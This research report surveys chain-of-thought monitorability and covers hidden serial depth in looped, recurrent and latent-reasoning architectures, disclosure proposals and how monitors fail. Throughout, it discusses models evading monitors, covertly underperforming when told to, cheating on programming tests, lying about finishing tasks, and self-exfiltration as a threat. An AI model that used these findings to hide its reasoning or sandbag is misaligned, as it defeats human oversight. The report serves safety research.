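Training also must not treat a token as a continuous quantity and adjust it using error signals from the passes that read it. That would tune the token to suit those passes, regardless of what it meant to a human reader.

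One can check all these conditions from the design and the training plan before training begins. But the measure doesn't account for how the text turns out, so if reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into gibberish, its tokens still count as readable.

Sheffield and colleagues also use a second definition with more powerful gates. Each gate can compute any function that takes two 32-bit values and returns one, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. A single gate can multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the results and apply a ReLU, which takes three gates in sequence under the first definition. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954 by this count, compared with 4,490 under the first definition. Depths from the two definitions cannot be compared directly, so a published depth means little unless the report also states which gates were used.

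The estimate for standard transformers from the start of this report uses the second kind of gate:

$$L \cdot (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

For Gemma 3 1B, with 26 layers, vectors of 1,152 numbers and up to 32,768 tokens, it gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed count. For a model with 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 131,072 tokens, it gives

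$$32 \times (4 \times 12 + 17 + 17) = 2{,}624$$

This depth stays the same if the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, but it rises to about 2,624,000 if the model instead takes 1,000 steps that pass on vectors nobody can read.

Ordinary scaling adds depth slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open-weight models grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. They estimate that current trends would increase depth by about 22% a year. No open-weight model with a written chain of thought has a depth above 17,000.

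Some depth is also irrelevant to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a rescaling procedure that adds about 200 gates in each of its 61 layers, or about 12,200 in total. The procedure works on only 16 numbers at a time and uses no learned parameters, so the model can hardly reason with it. Sheffield and colleagues regard counting these gates as a flaw in their measure.

### Gated DeltaNet and negative eigenvalues

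Among the designs that ease the state-tracking limit, Gated DeltaNet adds relatively little hidden depth. Each of its recurrent layers stores a matrix $S$ and updates it at every token. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use the update

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\alpha_t\,(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + v_t k_t^\top$$

Apart from $S_{t-1}$ and the identity matrix $I$, the layer computes everything on the right from token $t$. The unit vector $k_t$ selects which part of the stored content to change, and $v_t$ is the new content to write there. The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ lie between 0 and 1. A smaller $\alpha_t$ makes old content fade faster, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the update changes the selected part.

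Suppose one row of the matrix stores x = 5 and y = 8. Let $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1, and write nothing new. The update is then

$$(5,\ 8)\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = (8,\ 5)$$

so one token swaps the two values. The original Gated DeltaNet has $\beta_t$ where this version has $2\beta_t$. With the same numbers, it would replace both values with their average, 6.5, and the layer could no longer tell which was which.

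The versions differ in their eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks certain directions. A swap changes x − y from −3 to 3, which multiplies it by −1. In the original version, the corresponding eigenvalue is $1 - \beta_t$ (leaving out the fading), which is never negative, so an update can shrink x − y but cannot reverse its sign.

A Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues and a fixed number of bits can track any system with finitely many states, including five cups, at every length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* shows that the version without negative eigenvalues is also stronger than researchers had thought, since it can do every task that involves only overwriting and even some counting in cycles, such as parity. An earlier proof had ruled out parity, but it assumed exact arithmetic, and the new construction depends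 on rounding. Merrill and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use the version without negative eigenvalues, so having recurrent layers does not guarantee that a model can track swaps. Negative eigenvalues do not guarantee that training will succeed either, since the StateBench models that had them still failed on very long programs.

For older recurrent networks, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that the bound grows in proportion to the length of the text. Gated DeltaNet also updates its state at every token, but its updates are linear, so a circuit can combine two neighbouring updates into one without knowing the state they act on. It can therefore compose the updates in pairs, as with permutations, which takes 17 rounds for 131,072 tokens. If $k_t$ has 96 entries, as in Olmo Hybrid, each round multiplies 96-by-96 matrices. That takes about eight gates in sequence, so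 all the rounds take roughly 140 gates in sequence. A layer of the 32-layer transformer above has a depth of 82. By this rough count, replacing attention with Gated DeltaNet makes a layer two or three times as deep.

The rounds of pairing also get the design past the limit on five cups, because their number grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough for everything in NC1. But they add about the same depth with or without negative eigenvalues, so opaque serial depth does not show whether a model can track swaps.

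### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

Recurrent layers have a different weakness. Their stored matrix has a fixed size, so they cannot keep a long list and look up any entry, which attention does easily. Hybrid models use both recurrent and attention layers. Olmo Hybrid, the hybrid tested on StateBench, has three Gated DeltaNet layers before each attention layer.

Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can do tasks that neither attention nor recurrent layers can do alone. One example is running a program that stores a long list of bits, sets five variables to positions in the list, swaps the variables many times, and then returns the bit at the position stored in the first variable. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed-depth transformer can do this for every number of swaps. A purely recurrent model runs out of memory when the list gets long enough. A hybrid can follow the swaps with Gated DeltaNet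 and then fetch the bit with attention, or fetch all five bits first and swap those. When small models were trained on the task, the hybrid stayed accurate as the list and the number of swaps grew, while the transformer and the recurrent model got worse, as predicted.

With polynomially many filler tokens, a hybrid can solve every problem in NC1, including evaluating Boolean formulas. The proof uses Barrington's theorem. Attention translates the problem into a list of swaps of five objects, and Gated DeltaNet composes them. Filler therefore helps a hybrid more than it helps a standard transformer, which stays in TC0 however many filler tokens are added.

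Developers also have commercial reasons to build hybrids. Olmo Hybrid matched the comparable transformer, Olmo 3, on the knowledge benchmark MMLU after training on 49% fewer tokens. A Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1 megabyte of memory for its state, while an ordinary attention layer in the same configuration needs 512 megabytes for 32,000 tokens. Neither advantage requires the model to track swaps, and the pretrained hybrid had not learned to track them in the StateBench tests.

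### Looped transformers

Running a looped transformer's whole stack of layers $k$ times before it writes a token multiplies its depth by $k$ without adding parameters. A 60-layer model that runs its stack twice has the same depth as an ordinary 120-layer model.

The theorem about five cups still applies unless the number of loops grows with the length of the input. But even a few loops could let a model handle much longer lists. In the earlier example, a 60-layer model that composed permutations in pairs could handle about 33,000 of them, and running its layers twice would raise this to about a billion. Nobody has shown that large looped models learn to do this.

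Some looped models let the operator choose the number of loops after training. Their depth can vary between uses, so Sheffield and colleagues recommend tracking the greatest depth used in practice.

### Latent reasoning and full-bandwidth transformers

In latent reasoning, a model passes on intermediate results as hidden vectors instead of text. Meta's COCONUT feeds the vector from the last layer of one pass into the first layer of the next, in place of a token's embedding. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries about 17 bits, whereas a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can carry up to 65,536 bits.

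A model that carries a vector through extra steps between written tokens should be able to track anything it could track by writing. For example, the running product of a list of permutations fits easily into a vector, and each unwritten step would update it as a written step does. The total depth is the depth of one pass times the number of unwritten steps. The proofs about written chains imply that such a method exists, but they do not show that training finds it.

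Other designs reason in something more like tokens, either invented ones with no meaning in any human language or blends of several words' vectors. Sheffield and colleagues count both as unreadable, so every step adds to the depth.

A full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, carries hidden vectors from one token to the next alongside the text. In principle, it can update a hidden state at every token, so it could follow the cups without writing their positions. Its chain of thought might still look normal, because the hidden reasoning would not have to replace any of the text.

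The table below estimates the depth of the 32-layer example under each design, using the gates of Sheffield and colleagues.

| Design | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer, with any amount of written reasoning | 2,624 |
| Gated DeltaNet in 24 of the 32 layers | 5,500 |
| Whole stack looped four times | 10,500 |
| 1,000 latent steps | 2.6 million |
| Hidden vectors carried through 131,072 tokens | 344 million |

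These figures describe how much sequential computation a design allows, but a trained model may use only a small part of it. If a model can also store vectors in one session and read and rewrite them in later ones, its depth has no fixed limit.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability when it released GPT-6 Astra. Media reports suggested that Astra is a looped transformer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) states that OpenAI had not categorically confirmed this as of October 2026.

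Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the concerns by saying that the computation graphs of the company's frontier models, including Astra, have a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that depth includes everything the model computes between readable tokens, the limit rules out long latent reasoning but not looping, since a shallow stack of layers could easily loop two or three times and stay within it.

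The comparison with GPT-4 is also hard to interpret, because outsiders do not know how deep GPT-4 is. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. If depth grows 22% a year, even a doubling would normally take three to four years. Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a plausible contributor to Astra's lower monitorability, but the cause is unclear, and better pretraining could also have contributed.

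Critics have also raised an objection about the cache, where a transformer stores vectors from earlier tokens so that later tokens can attend to them. In a typical looped model, each loop has its own part of the cache, so the first loop at a new token reads only what the first loop stored at earlier tokens. But Jonas Geiping and colleagues, who built the looped model Huginn, also described a version in which loops share parts of the cache, so the first loop at one token can read what the last loop stored at the previous token.

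This lets later layers pass results back to earlier ones without writing them in the text. A result that has gone through all the loops at one token can enter an early layer at the next token and go through the loops again. The hidden depth then grows with the number of tokens, even if the model loops only twice at each one. Sheffield and colleagues agree that a shared cache would have this effect. The reassurance about Astra therefore depends on whether OpenAI measured depth over the whole generated text or only within the computation for one token.

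Pachocki does not say which in his statement, and there is no public evidence that Astra shares a cache in this way. As of November 2026, public sources also did not establish whether Astra loops at all, how many loops it uses, or whether OpenAI trained it with more loops than it uses when serving customers.

### Tests of looped models

In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang tested whether looping makes a chain of thought less informative. They used ByteDance's two Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and normally loop four times, and ran them with four, six and eight loops.

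Each question came with a hint. In five of the eight tasks, the hint was the right answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it was a condition the answer should take into account. Another model, the monitor, judged whether the chain of thought revealed that the hint had influenced the answer.

A model may solve some questions without needing the hint, so the score allows for this. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the success rates with and without the hint, and $m$ is the share of successes with the hint that the monitor flags, then

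$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{m}{(p_1 - p_0)/p_1},\ 1\right)$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one of four attempts without the hint and in all four with it. At least three quarters of its successes then depend on the hint. If the monitor flags two of the four, the score is 0.5/0.75, or 67%.

The table shows the average scores in the standard setting, where nobody told the models to hide anything.

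| Model | What the monitor reads | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 2.6B | chain of thought | 72.2% | 72.2% | 71.9% |
| Ouro 1.4B | chain of thought | 71.0% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Ouro 2.6B | final response only | 35.9% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Ouro 1.4B | final response only | 33.0% | 23.4% | 16.9% |

Extra loops hardly changed the average scores for the chain of thought, but scores on individual tasks changed much more. The smaller model's score fell from 50% to 33% on science questions and rose from 36% to 59% on health questions. Its final responses became much less informative, mainly in the tasks on legal judgments and preferences. For that model, the chain of thought became more valuable to a monitor with more loops.

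These results are weak evidence about a model trained to make full use of greater depth. Doubling the loops raised the Ouro models' average accuracy without hints by only one or two percentage points, so the extra loops probably added little useful reasoning. Mentioning a hint requires no long calculation, so the tests are also weak evidence about tasks where a model would otherwise have to write out its steps.

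Wang and colleagues also tested Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice. It scored 81.4%, compared with 66.1% to 76.9% for six models without loops that were similar in size or depth. This shows that a looped model's chain of thought can be at least as informative as those of comparable models without loops. It does not show that looping helps, because the models had different training data.

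### Proposals to disclose depth

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls on AI companies to publish externally verified reports of their models' opaque serial depth. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. Ideally, a company would give the depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated by the same method. OpenAI's comparison with GPT-4 has a similar form, but outsiders cannot check it because the reference model is secret.

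Redwood Research suggests that the verifiers could interview employees without needing to see the architecture. Employees would also have a way to report false claims to the verifiers. Companies would also let outside experts review their evidence on monitorability, perhaps every six months, and publish a policy on how they trade off monitorability against performance when choosing an architecture.

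Measuring depth alone would miss some important changes. If many agents exchanged hidden vectors instead of text, they could do a lot of work together that people can't read, with only a small increase in depth. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to say whether their agents communicate this way.

Davies and Bearman propose broader disclosure, with qualified outsiders given access to raw chains of thought and to the relevant details of a model's architecture. Companies would also report how readable and faithful the reasoning is, how much harmful behaviour their monitors miss, and how much the chain of thought helps those monitors. When Davies and Bearman compared the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, no company had reported everything on this list, but each item had been reported by at least one of them.

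Architecture details may be the hardest information to obtain. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic would generally try to share them with outside evaluators if they were highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that they could easily leak. Disclosure may also have little effect on what companies release. OpenAI's report on Astra drew considerable criticism, but the company released the model anyway.

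## Whether reasoning that must be written is also legible

A monitor gains from a written chain of thought only if it can understand the text. Korbak and colleagues made the best-known case that it often can. Leaving out their many qualifications, the argument has four steps:

1. A transformer can carry out a long enough chain of dependent steps only by passing intermediate results through written tokens.
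2. Models learn to use tokens from human text during pretraining, so the tokens keep roughly their ordinary meanings.
3. The most harmful things a model could do require long chains of dependent steps.
4. So people can read the reasoning behind the most harmful things a model could do.

The research on depth supports only step 1, which follows directly from the design of a standard transformer. It is harder to show that a particular task needs such a long chain of steps. The proof for five cups assumes that TC0 ≠ NC1, and nobody has a comparable proof for planning a cyberattack.

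Depth also doesn't affect what the tokens mean. The Necessity theorem of He and colleagues would still hold if the chain were written in a private code, and their shuffling experiments test whether the model can still extract an answer, not whether a person could.

Korbak and colleagues claim only that people can understand the text "by default". They expect many severe harms to require difficult reasoning, especially harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control. But they leave open whether this is true of the most serious harms in general. They also point out that a chain might contain only harmless-looking reasoning even when the task is hard. The conclusion therefore requires, in addition to the first three steps, that the model has to write the part a monitor needs to see.

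### Control over the text

A model that can reshape its chain of thought on request might also be able to leave information out of it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, introduced a test called CoT-Control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a question from a standard benchmark with one instruction about the chain of thought, such as writing it only in lowercase letters.

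The 13 models tested followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their chain of thought that they were failing to comply, then kept failing. Larger models did somewhat better, but all models did worse when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning reduced one small Olmo model's score by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

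OpenAI found these results reassuring, but later models followed the instruction far more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that, on chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed it 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. UK AISI found a similar rise in its own test, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra, although Astra's control was much weaker over longer stretches of reasoning. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, whereas the Olmo model's fell. OpenAI has not found the cause, but it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training and that the architecture is not responsible.

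A model's ability to follow formatting instructions is a rough proxy for its ability to evade a monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) compared twelve models on eight such instructions. Models that were good at adding text also tended to be good at restyling it, but did not tend to be good at leaving something out. Skill at adding or restyling text mostly correlated with higher monitorability, while skill at leaving things out often correlated with lower monitorability. An overall controllability score can therefore rise for harmless reasons. This probably doesn't explain much of Astra's increase, which appeared in all eight types of instruction that OpenAI tested.

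Controllability also doesn't show whether words keep their meanings. UK AISI looked at this more directly by reading Astra's raw reasoning. It found the style compressed but generally understandable, with more unclear phrases than in earlier models' reasoning. Some of those phrases would probably make sense to a reader with more context. There was also preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible late in a long task.

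In another test, OpenAI told Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems, which normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, while it worked on programming tasks. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw both its chain of thought and its actions detected this every time. This is some of the best evidence that long reasoning in current models stays recognisable. However, the monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, and recognising a topic is easier than following an argument.

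### Faithful text and useful text

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue from two case studies that a chain's faithfulness to the model's real reasons does not establish its monitorability, or vice versa. Researchers sometimes treat either property as evidence of the other.

In one study, models analysed code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in one model's internal vectors associated with identifying a flaw, and removed the information along it. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions instead. The difference is modest, but it suggests that the step the model described in its reasoning had some influence on its answer.

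Three language models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect, using the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Their majority verdict was right 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time. They identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses across the three models they judged. In one case, a model wrote that null characters hidden in a piece of text would cause a memory overflow. All three judges accepted this, but the human reviewers saw that the mechanism was impossible.

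The other study added hints from supposed authorities to factual questions. In a small set of cases, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but so did a rule that used only the final answer. Seven analyses of the model's internals found no compact mechanism behind the changes. The monitor's success therefore gave no evidence that the reasoning was faithful.

The security study shows that written reasoning can be available without helping the reader. It doesn't show that monitors would miss an openly stated plan to cause harm, because assessing a technical argument is often harder than noticing bad intentions. Davies and Bearman describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions, and every type of failure they found in the literature breaks at least one.

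### Legibility depends on training

Training after pretraining can reduce or increase monitorability, which suggests that pretraining alone does not fix the meaning of tokens. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that training with rewards that do not match what the developer wants can reduce monitorability.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to reverse such losses. They rewarded a model for chains that carry a lot of information about what it does next. For each prompt, the model writes several chains, each followed by an output. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives output $i$ after its own chain, $\bar{p}_i$ the average probability that it gives the same output after each of the chains, and $T_i$ the length of the output in tokens. The reward for chain $i$ is

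$$r_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\,\log\frac{p_i}{\bar{p}_i}$$

Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.3 on average across all the chains. The reward is then log 3, or about 1.1. A chain that could precede any output equally well has a reward of zero.

The model could also earn this reward by writing in a private code, since such a code can carry information about the output. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain, to discourage it from giving existing words new meanings.

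The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains. Another model rated how much of the necessary reasoning each chain contained and how easy it was to understand. They combined the two ratings into a score from 0 to 4. Training for shorter chains lowered the average score on a set of hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56.3% of this loss and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. On AIME mathematics problems, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss.

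Another experiment used a small Qwen model that often cheated on programming tests and did not admit it in its reasoning. After the new training, a monitor still missed most of the cheating, but the share it caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The model's rate of cheating also fell from 86.3% to 26.6%. These results show that developers can improve legibility, but also that step 2 describes a result of training, which further training can change.

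### What monitors gain from the chain

OpenAI published the broadest comparison of monitors with and without access to reasoning in December 2025. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, and Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, give the details. There are three kinds of test:

- **Intervention.** The researchers change something in the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether this influenced the answer.
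- **Process.** The model solves a mathematics or physics problem that has only a few known solutions, and the monitor looks for evidence that it used one of them.
- **Outcome.** The monitor tries to detect something that the researchers can check independently. If a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes the tests, for instance, the model must have cheated.

The main score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. The process tests use only the share of positive cases caught.

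Guan and colleagues found that monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that read only actions and final answers. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer chains were usually easier to monitor, and two large reinforcement learning runs did not materially reduce monitorability. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power.

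These results show that chains of thought were useful to monitors, but not that the models had to write them. A model may write out its reasoning simply because it tends to. One exception was a set of tasks called Flaky-tools, in which the model lacked a tool or information it needed, and the monitor had to detect whether it lied about having finished. Monitors missed a substantial share of these lies. Guan and colleagues suggest that the model probably had no need to reason in writing, because it only had to say that the task was done.

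### Short decisions in long tasks

A decision to misbehave can be short even if carrying it out takes many steps. An agent with a long list of renamed files may have to write out intermediate results to determine which name now belongs to the payroll data. But it could decide in a single pass to upload that data. The text would then show the agent carefully tracking files, as an honest agent's would.

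In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of necessity. Their example is a model that diagnoses patients and a monitor that must determine whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis.

| Level | What is necessary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | possibly nothing | the model can diagnose the patient without writing |
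| 1 | a chain, to reach the answer | the model has to convert laboratory values in writing, but can take age into account in one pass |
| 2 | a chain, to process what the monitor is looking for | age affects the written calculation and cannot enter separately |
| 3 | several passes in a row devoted mainly to what the monitor is looking for | the model has to reason at length about age |

Their main experiments tested level 1 with Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models. They counted a chain as necessary if the model gave the target answer less than 1% of the time without one. They measured how much one piece of information about the patient mattered by comparing success rates with and without it, as Wang and colleagues did with hints.

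On a hard thyroid diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a chain of thought, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues also found failures at level 2. They expect chains to become monitorable at level 3 if the model has to use enough consecutive passes on the matter, but they did not test this.

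The experiment shows that a monitor can miss an influence on an answer even when the model could not have reached that answer without writing out its reasoning. However, a shift in the odds of a diagnosis is quite different from a plan to sabotage a company, and an agent may be more explicit about the plan.

### Simple and complex hints

On some harder tasks, models do seem to write out the relevant reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues found that Gemini models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but rarely did so when using the hint required a calculation. Dhoot and Yixiong Hao repeated the test on 11 models from six families in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026). For each model, they chose 60 questions it usually answered correctly and added hints that pointed to a wrong answer.

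Every model sometimes followed a simple hint without mentioning it, and did so more often than it chose the same wrong answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, the difference was at most about 5 points. When models used a complex hint, they usually wrote out the calculation.

This fits step 1 of the argument, but it has another possible explanation. A model may have ignored a complex hint because it could not use the hint, or because it could but was less likely to follow one that required reasoning. Dhoot acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate these possibilities.

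Whether a hint required writing also depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply large numbers without a chain of thought, while most of the other models could not. Even when models could use a hint without writing anything, they mentioned it more than 70% of the time. Models therefore write much of what monitors can read today out of habit, not because they need to. As models get better at reasoning without writing, which OpenAI's lifecycle study links to better pretraining, monitoring will depend more on these habits.

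### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI repeated its monitorability tests on Astra without telling the model to hide anything. Monitors that read only the chain of thought and monitors that saw everything both did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most chain lengths. Monitors that read only actions did better with Astra, but partly because of quirks in the tests and, in one task, because Astra disguised its misconduct less well.

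Most of the drop came from chains that were shorter or almost empty. The gap narrowed when the two models wrote chains of equal length, but it remained in some tests. In one of these, patients offered their own opinion about a diagnosis. This opinion influenced Astra's answers, but the reasons in the chain appeared independent of the patient's opinion.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could evade monitors when told to. In one test, models deliberately gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge. When the instructions also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the chain caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra covertly underperforming. This misconduct also needs little reasoning, since a model that knows the right answer only has to give a different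 one.

In most sabotage tests, monitors that read both Astra's reasoning and its actions did far better than those that read only its reasoning. In one test, Astra followed instructions to attack a planted target. Just telling Astra about a monitor that read only its reasoning made that monitor miss attacks it would otherwise have caught. A monitor with full access still caught all of them.

In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says that it saw no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and that the risk of evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That conclusion is too optimistic if only the harmless part of a task requires written reasoning, because a model could then do that part openly and decide on the harmful part in a single pass. The mathematics test does not rule this out, because the forbidden activity in that test was the long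 calculation itself.

### How much must be legible

The research on depth gives a minimum for how much a model must write. Let $D$ be the number of sequential steps that a task requires, and $d$ the most that the model can do in one pass. A model that writes $k$ tokens before its answer makes $k + 1$ passes, so it can finish only if $(k+1)d \ge D$, which means

$$k \ge \frac{D}{d} - 1$$

The 100-layer transformer described earlier has a depth of about 8,300 gates. If a task needed a million gates in sequence, that model would have to write at least 120 tokens. A model that can take 1,000 latent steps has a depth of 2.6 million gates, so it might not have to write any tokens.

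The formula is hard to use in practice because nobody knows $D$ for any seriously harmful task. It also counts tokens regardless of their meaning. Some or all of the 120 tokens could concern harmless parts of the task, or be in a form that no person understands. So nobody has proved that any legible reasoning is necessary.

Evidence from Astra, mainly on mathematics problems, suggests that monitors of current models will usually detect an activity that itself takes a thousand or more tokens of reasoning, provided they know what to look for and see the model's actions as well as its reasoning. No result implies that a model must write anything about misconduct that takes only a short decision.

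## What the limits predict about models that monitor agents

A monitor is usually a transformer too, so the limits on the agent also apply to it. How much these limits matter depends on how the monitor reaches its verdict.

A one-pass classifier reads the transcript and immediately outputs a label or score. He et al. give the example of Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every possible answer after a single pass. Its intended uses include guardrails, which block unsafe requests or actions. Unless it reasons in hidden tokens first, a monitor that gives its verdict before explaining it is also a one-pass classifier, because the explanation can't change the verdict.

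A monitor that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict can follow a changing state for as long as it keeps writing and makes no mistakes. A monitor with tools can use an ordinary program to track the state, for example by running a script over the log or querying the system for its current state.

### Checking a chain in one pass

He and colleagues apply their Locality theorem to process reward models, which grade each step of another model's reasoning. A grader that reads the whole chain in one pass is a shallow circuit. So it can check a chain only if a shallow computation can derive each step from the input and a fixed number of earlier steps.

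If an agent keeps swapping the labels of five servers and writes out all five labels after every swap, the grader can check every step in parallel, as it can with running products.

Now suppose the agent writes only its conclusion, "staging is now server 4". A grader that could verify such claims in one pass could also find the answer in one pass by checking all five servers in parallel and picking the one that passes. Parallel checks add no depth, so this would be a fixed-depth method for tracking five objects. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no such method works for lists of every length. The same problem arises when a chain has a gap in the middle that only serial work can fill, because the grader would have to redo that work.

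This argument works because there are only five possible answers. He and colleagues claim more generally that a shallow verifier for a bare conclusion would also be a shallow solver. That claim is too strong. TC0 circuits can multiply, so one pass could in principle check that two given numbers multiply to a third, but nobody knows a shallow way to find the factors of a large number.

The size of the gap between labels also matters. If the agent writes the labels after every tenth swap, the grader has to compose only ten swaps per gap, however long the log is. In theory, the grader can handle any gap that doesn't grow with the log, but even tiny gaps may be too large for current models. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) tested whether Qwen3.8-27B could compose two rearrangements of five items. Without visible reasoning, the model was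 right in 3 of 100 cases and usually repeated the latest rearrangement. When it wrote out intermediate steps, it was right in 96. A model this weak at composing might fail to check even a single step of some chains, though a swap of two labels is simpler than an arbitrary rearrangement.

### Forty swaps and a wipe

Suppose an agent manages five servers. Server 1, initially labelled "production", holds a company's customer database, and server 2, initially labelled "staging", holds disposable test data. While testing a deployment script, the agent swaps the labels of two servers at a time, 40 times. It intends to leave every label where it started but loses track, and then wipes the server labelled "staging". Its reasoning contains no bad intentions for a monitor to find. The wipe is harmless if the label is back on server 2, but it destroys the customer database if the label is on server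 1.

If the log contains only commands, such as "swap labels 2 5", the monitor has to follow the label through all 40 swaps. Suppose the agent picks the pairs at random. Four of the ten possible pairs include the server that currently has the "staging" label, so about 16 of the 40 swaps move it. Which 16 depends on where the earlier swaps left it. A monitor that overlooks $k$ of the swaps but handles the rest correctly will name the right server with probability

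$$\frac{1}{5} + \frac{4}{5}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

This is 60% for one overlooked swap, 40% for two and 30% for three.

If the system prints all five labels after each command, the monitor only has to find the last printout before the wipe. The number of swaps no longer affects the depth of computation required, although a longer log may make that printout harder to find.

A log that only overwrites values is about as easy to track. If the commands have the form "set staging to server 4", the last one that sets "staging" gives its current value. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that frontier models did well on overwriting but fell to chance accuracy on long programs with swaps.

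The table's entries for each kind of monitor are predictions, because no published test appears to have given monitors the same history in all three forms.

| Log | One-pass classifier | Monitor that writes reasoning | Monitor that runs a script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap commands alone | names the right server about one time in five | right, if it traces every swap | right |
| Labels printed after each command | right, if it finds the last printout | right | right |
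| Overwriting commands | right, if it finds the last relevant line | right | right |

The one-pass classifier will probably fail at 40 swaps because ordinary training does not seem to teach models to compose swaps in one pass, judging by Lee's two-step test and the earlier tests of Olmo and Qwen models. The theorem about five cups does not guarantee this failure. Composing 40 swaps in pairs takes only six rounds, and small eight-layer transformers trained only to track rearrangements have tracked about 110 of them.

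A monitor that can't tell where the label is will flag harmful and harmless wipes equally often. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, measure this with

$$J = \text{catch rate} - \text{false rejection rate}$$

which is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. A lenient monitor that approves every wipe and a nervous one that blocks every wipe both have a $J$ of 0.

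Lenient errors may be more common, because models that lose track often answer with an old state. When Lee gave Qwen3.5-397B documents in which five people swapped rooms 1,000 times, it answered with the rooms they had started in, even with reasoning switched on. A monitor that assumed the original labels would approve every wipe of "staging". After 40 random swaps, the "staging" label is on the database server in one run out of five, and the monitor would miss all of those cases. Because it would never raise a false alarm, its developers might not notice the problem if their tests contained few accidents.

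### Rereading the transcript

The main objection to this prediction is that monitors rarely have to compose 40 updates, because agents repeatedly list files and check settings. Mozer and colleagues give a related explanation for why transformers do well despite their weakness at state tracking. A transformer can reexamine its entire input, so it can often turn a tracking problem into retrieval. It can also split the state into parts and update each separately, such as the locations of two people who move independently.

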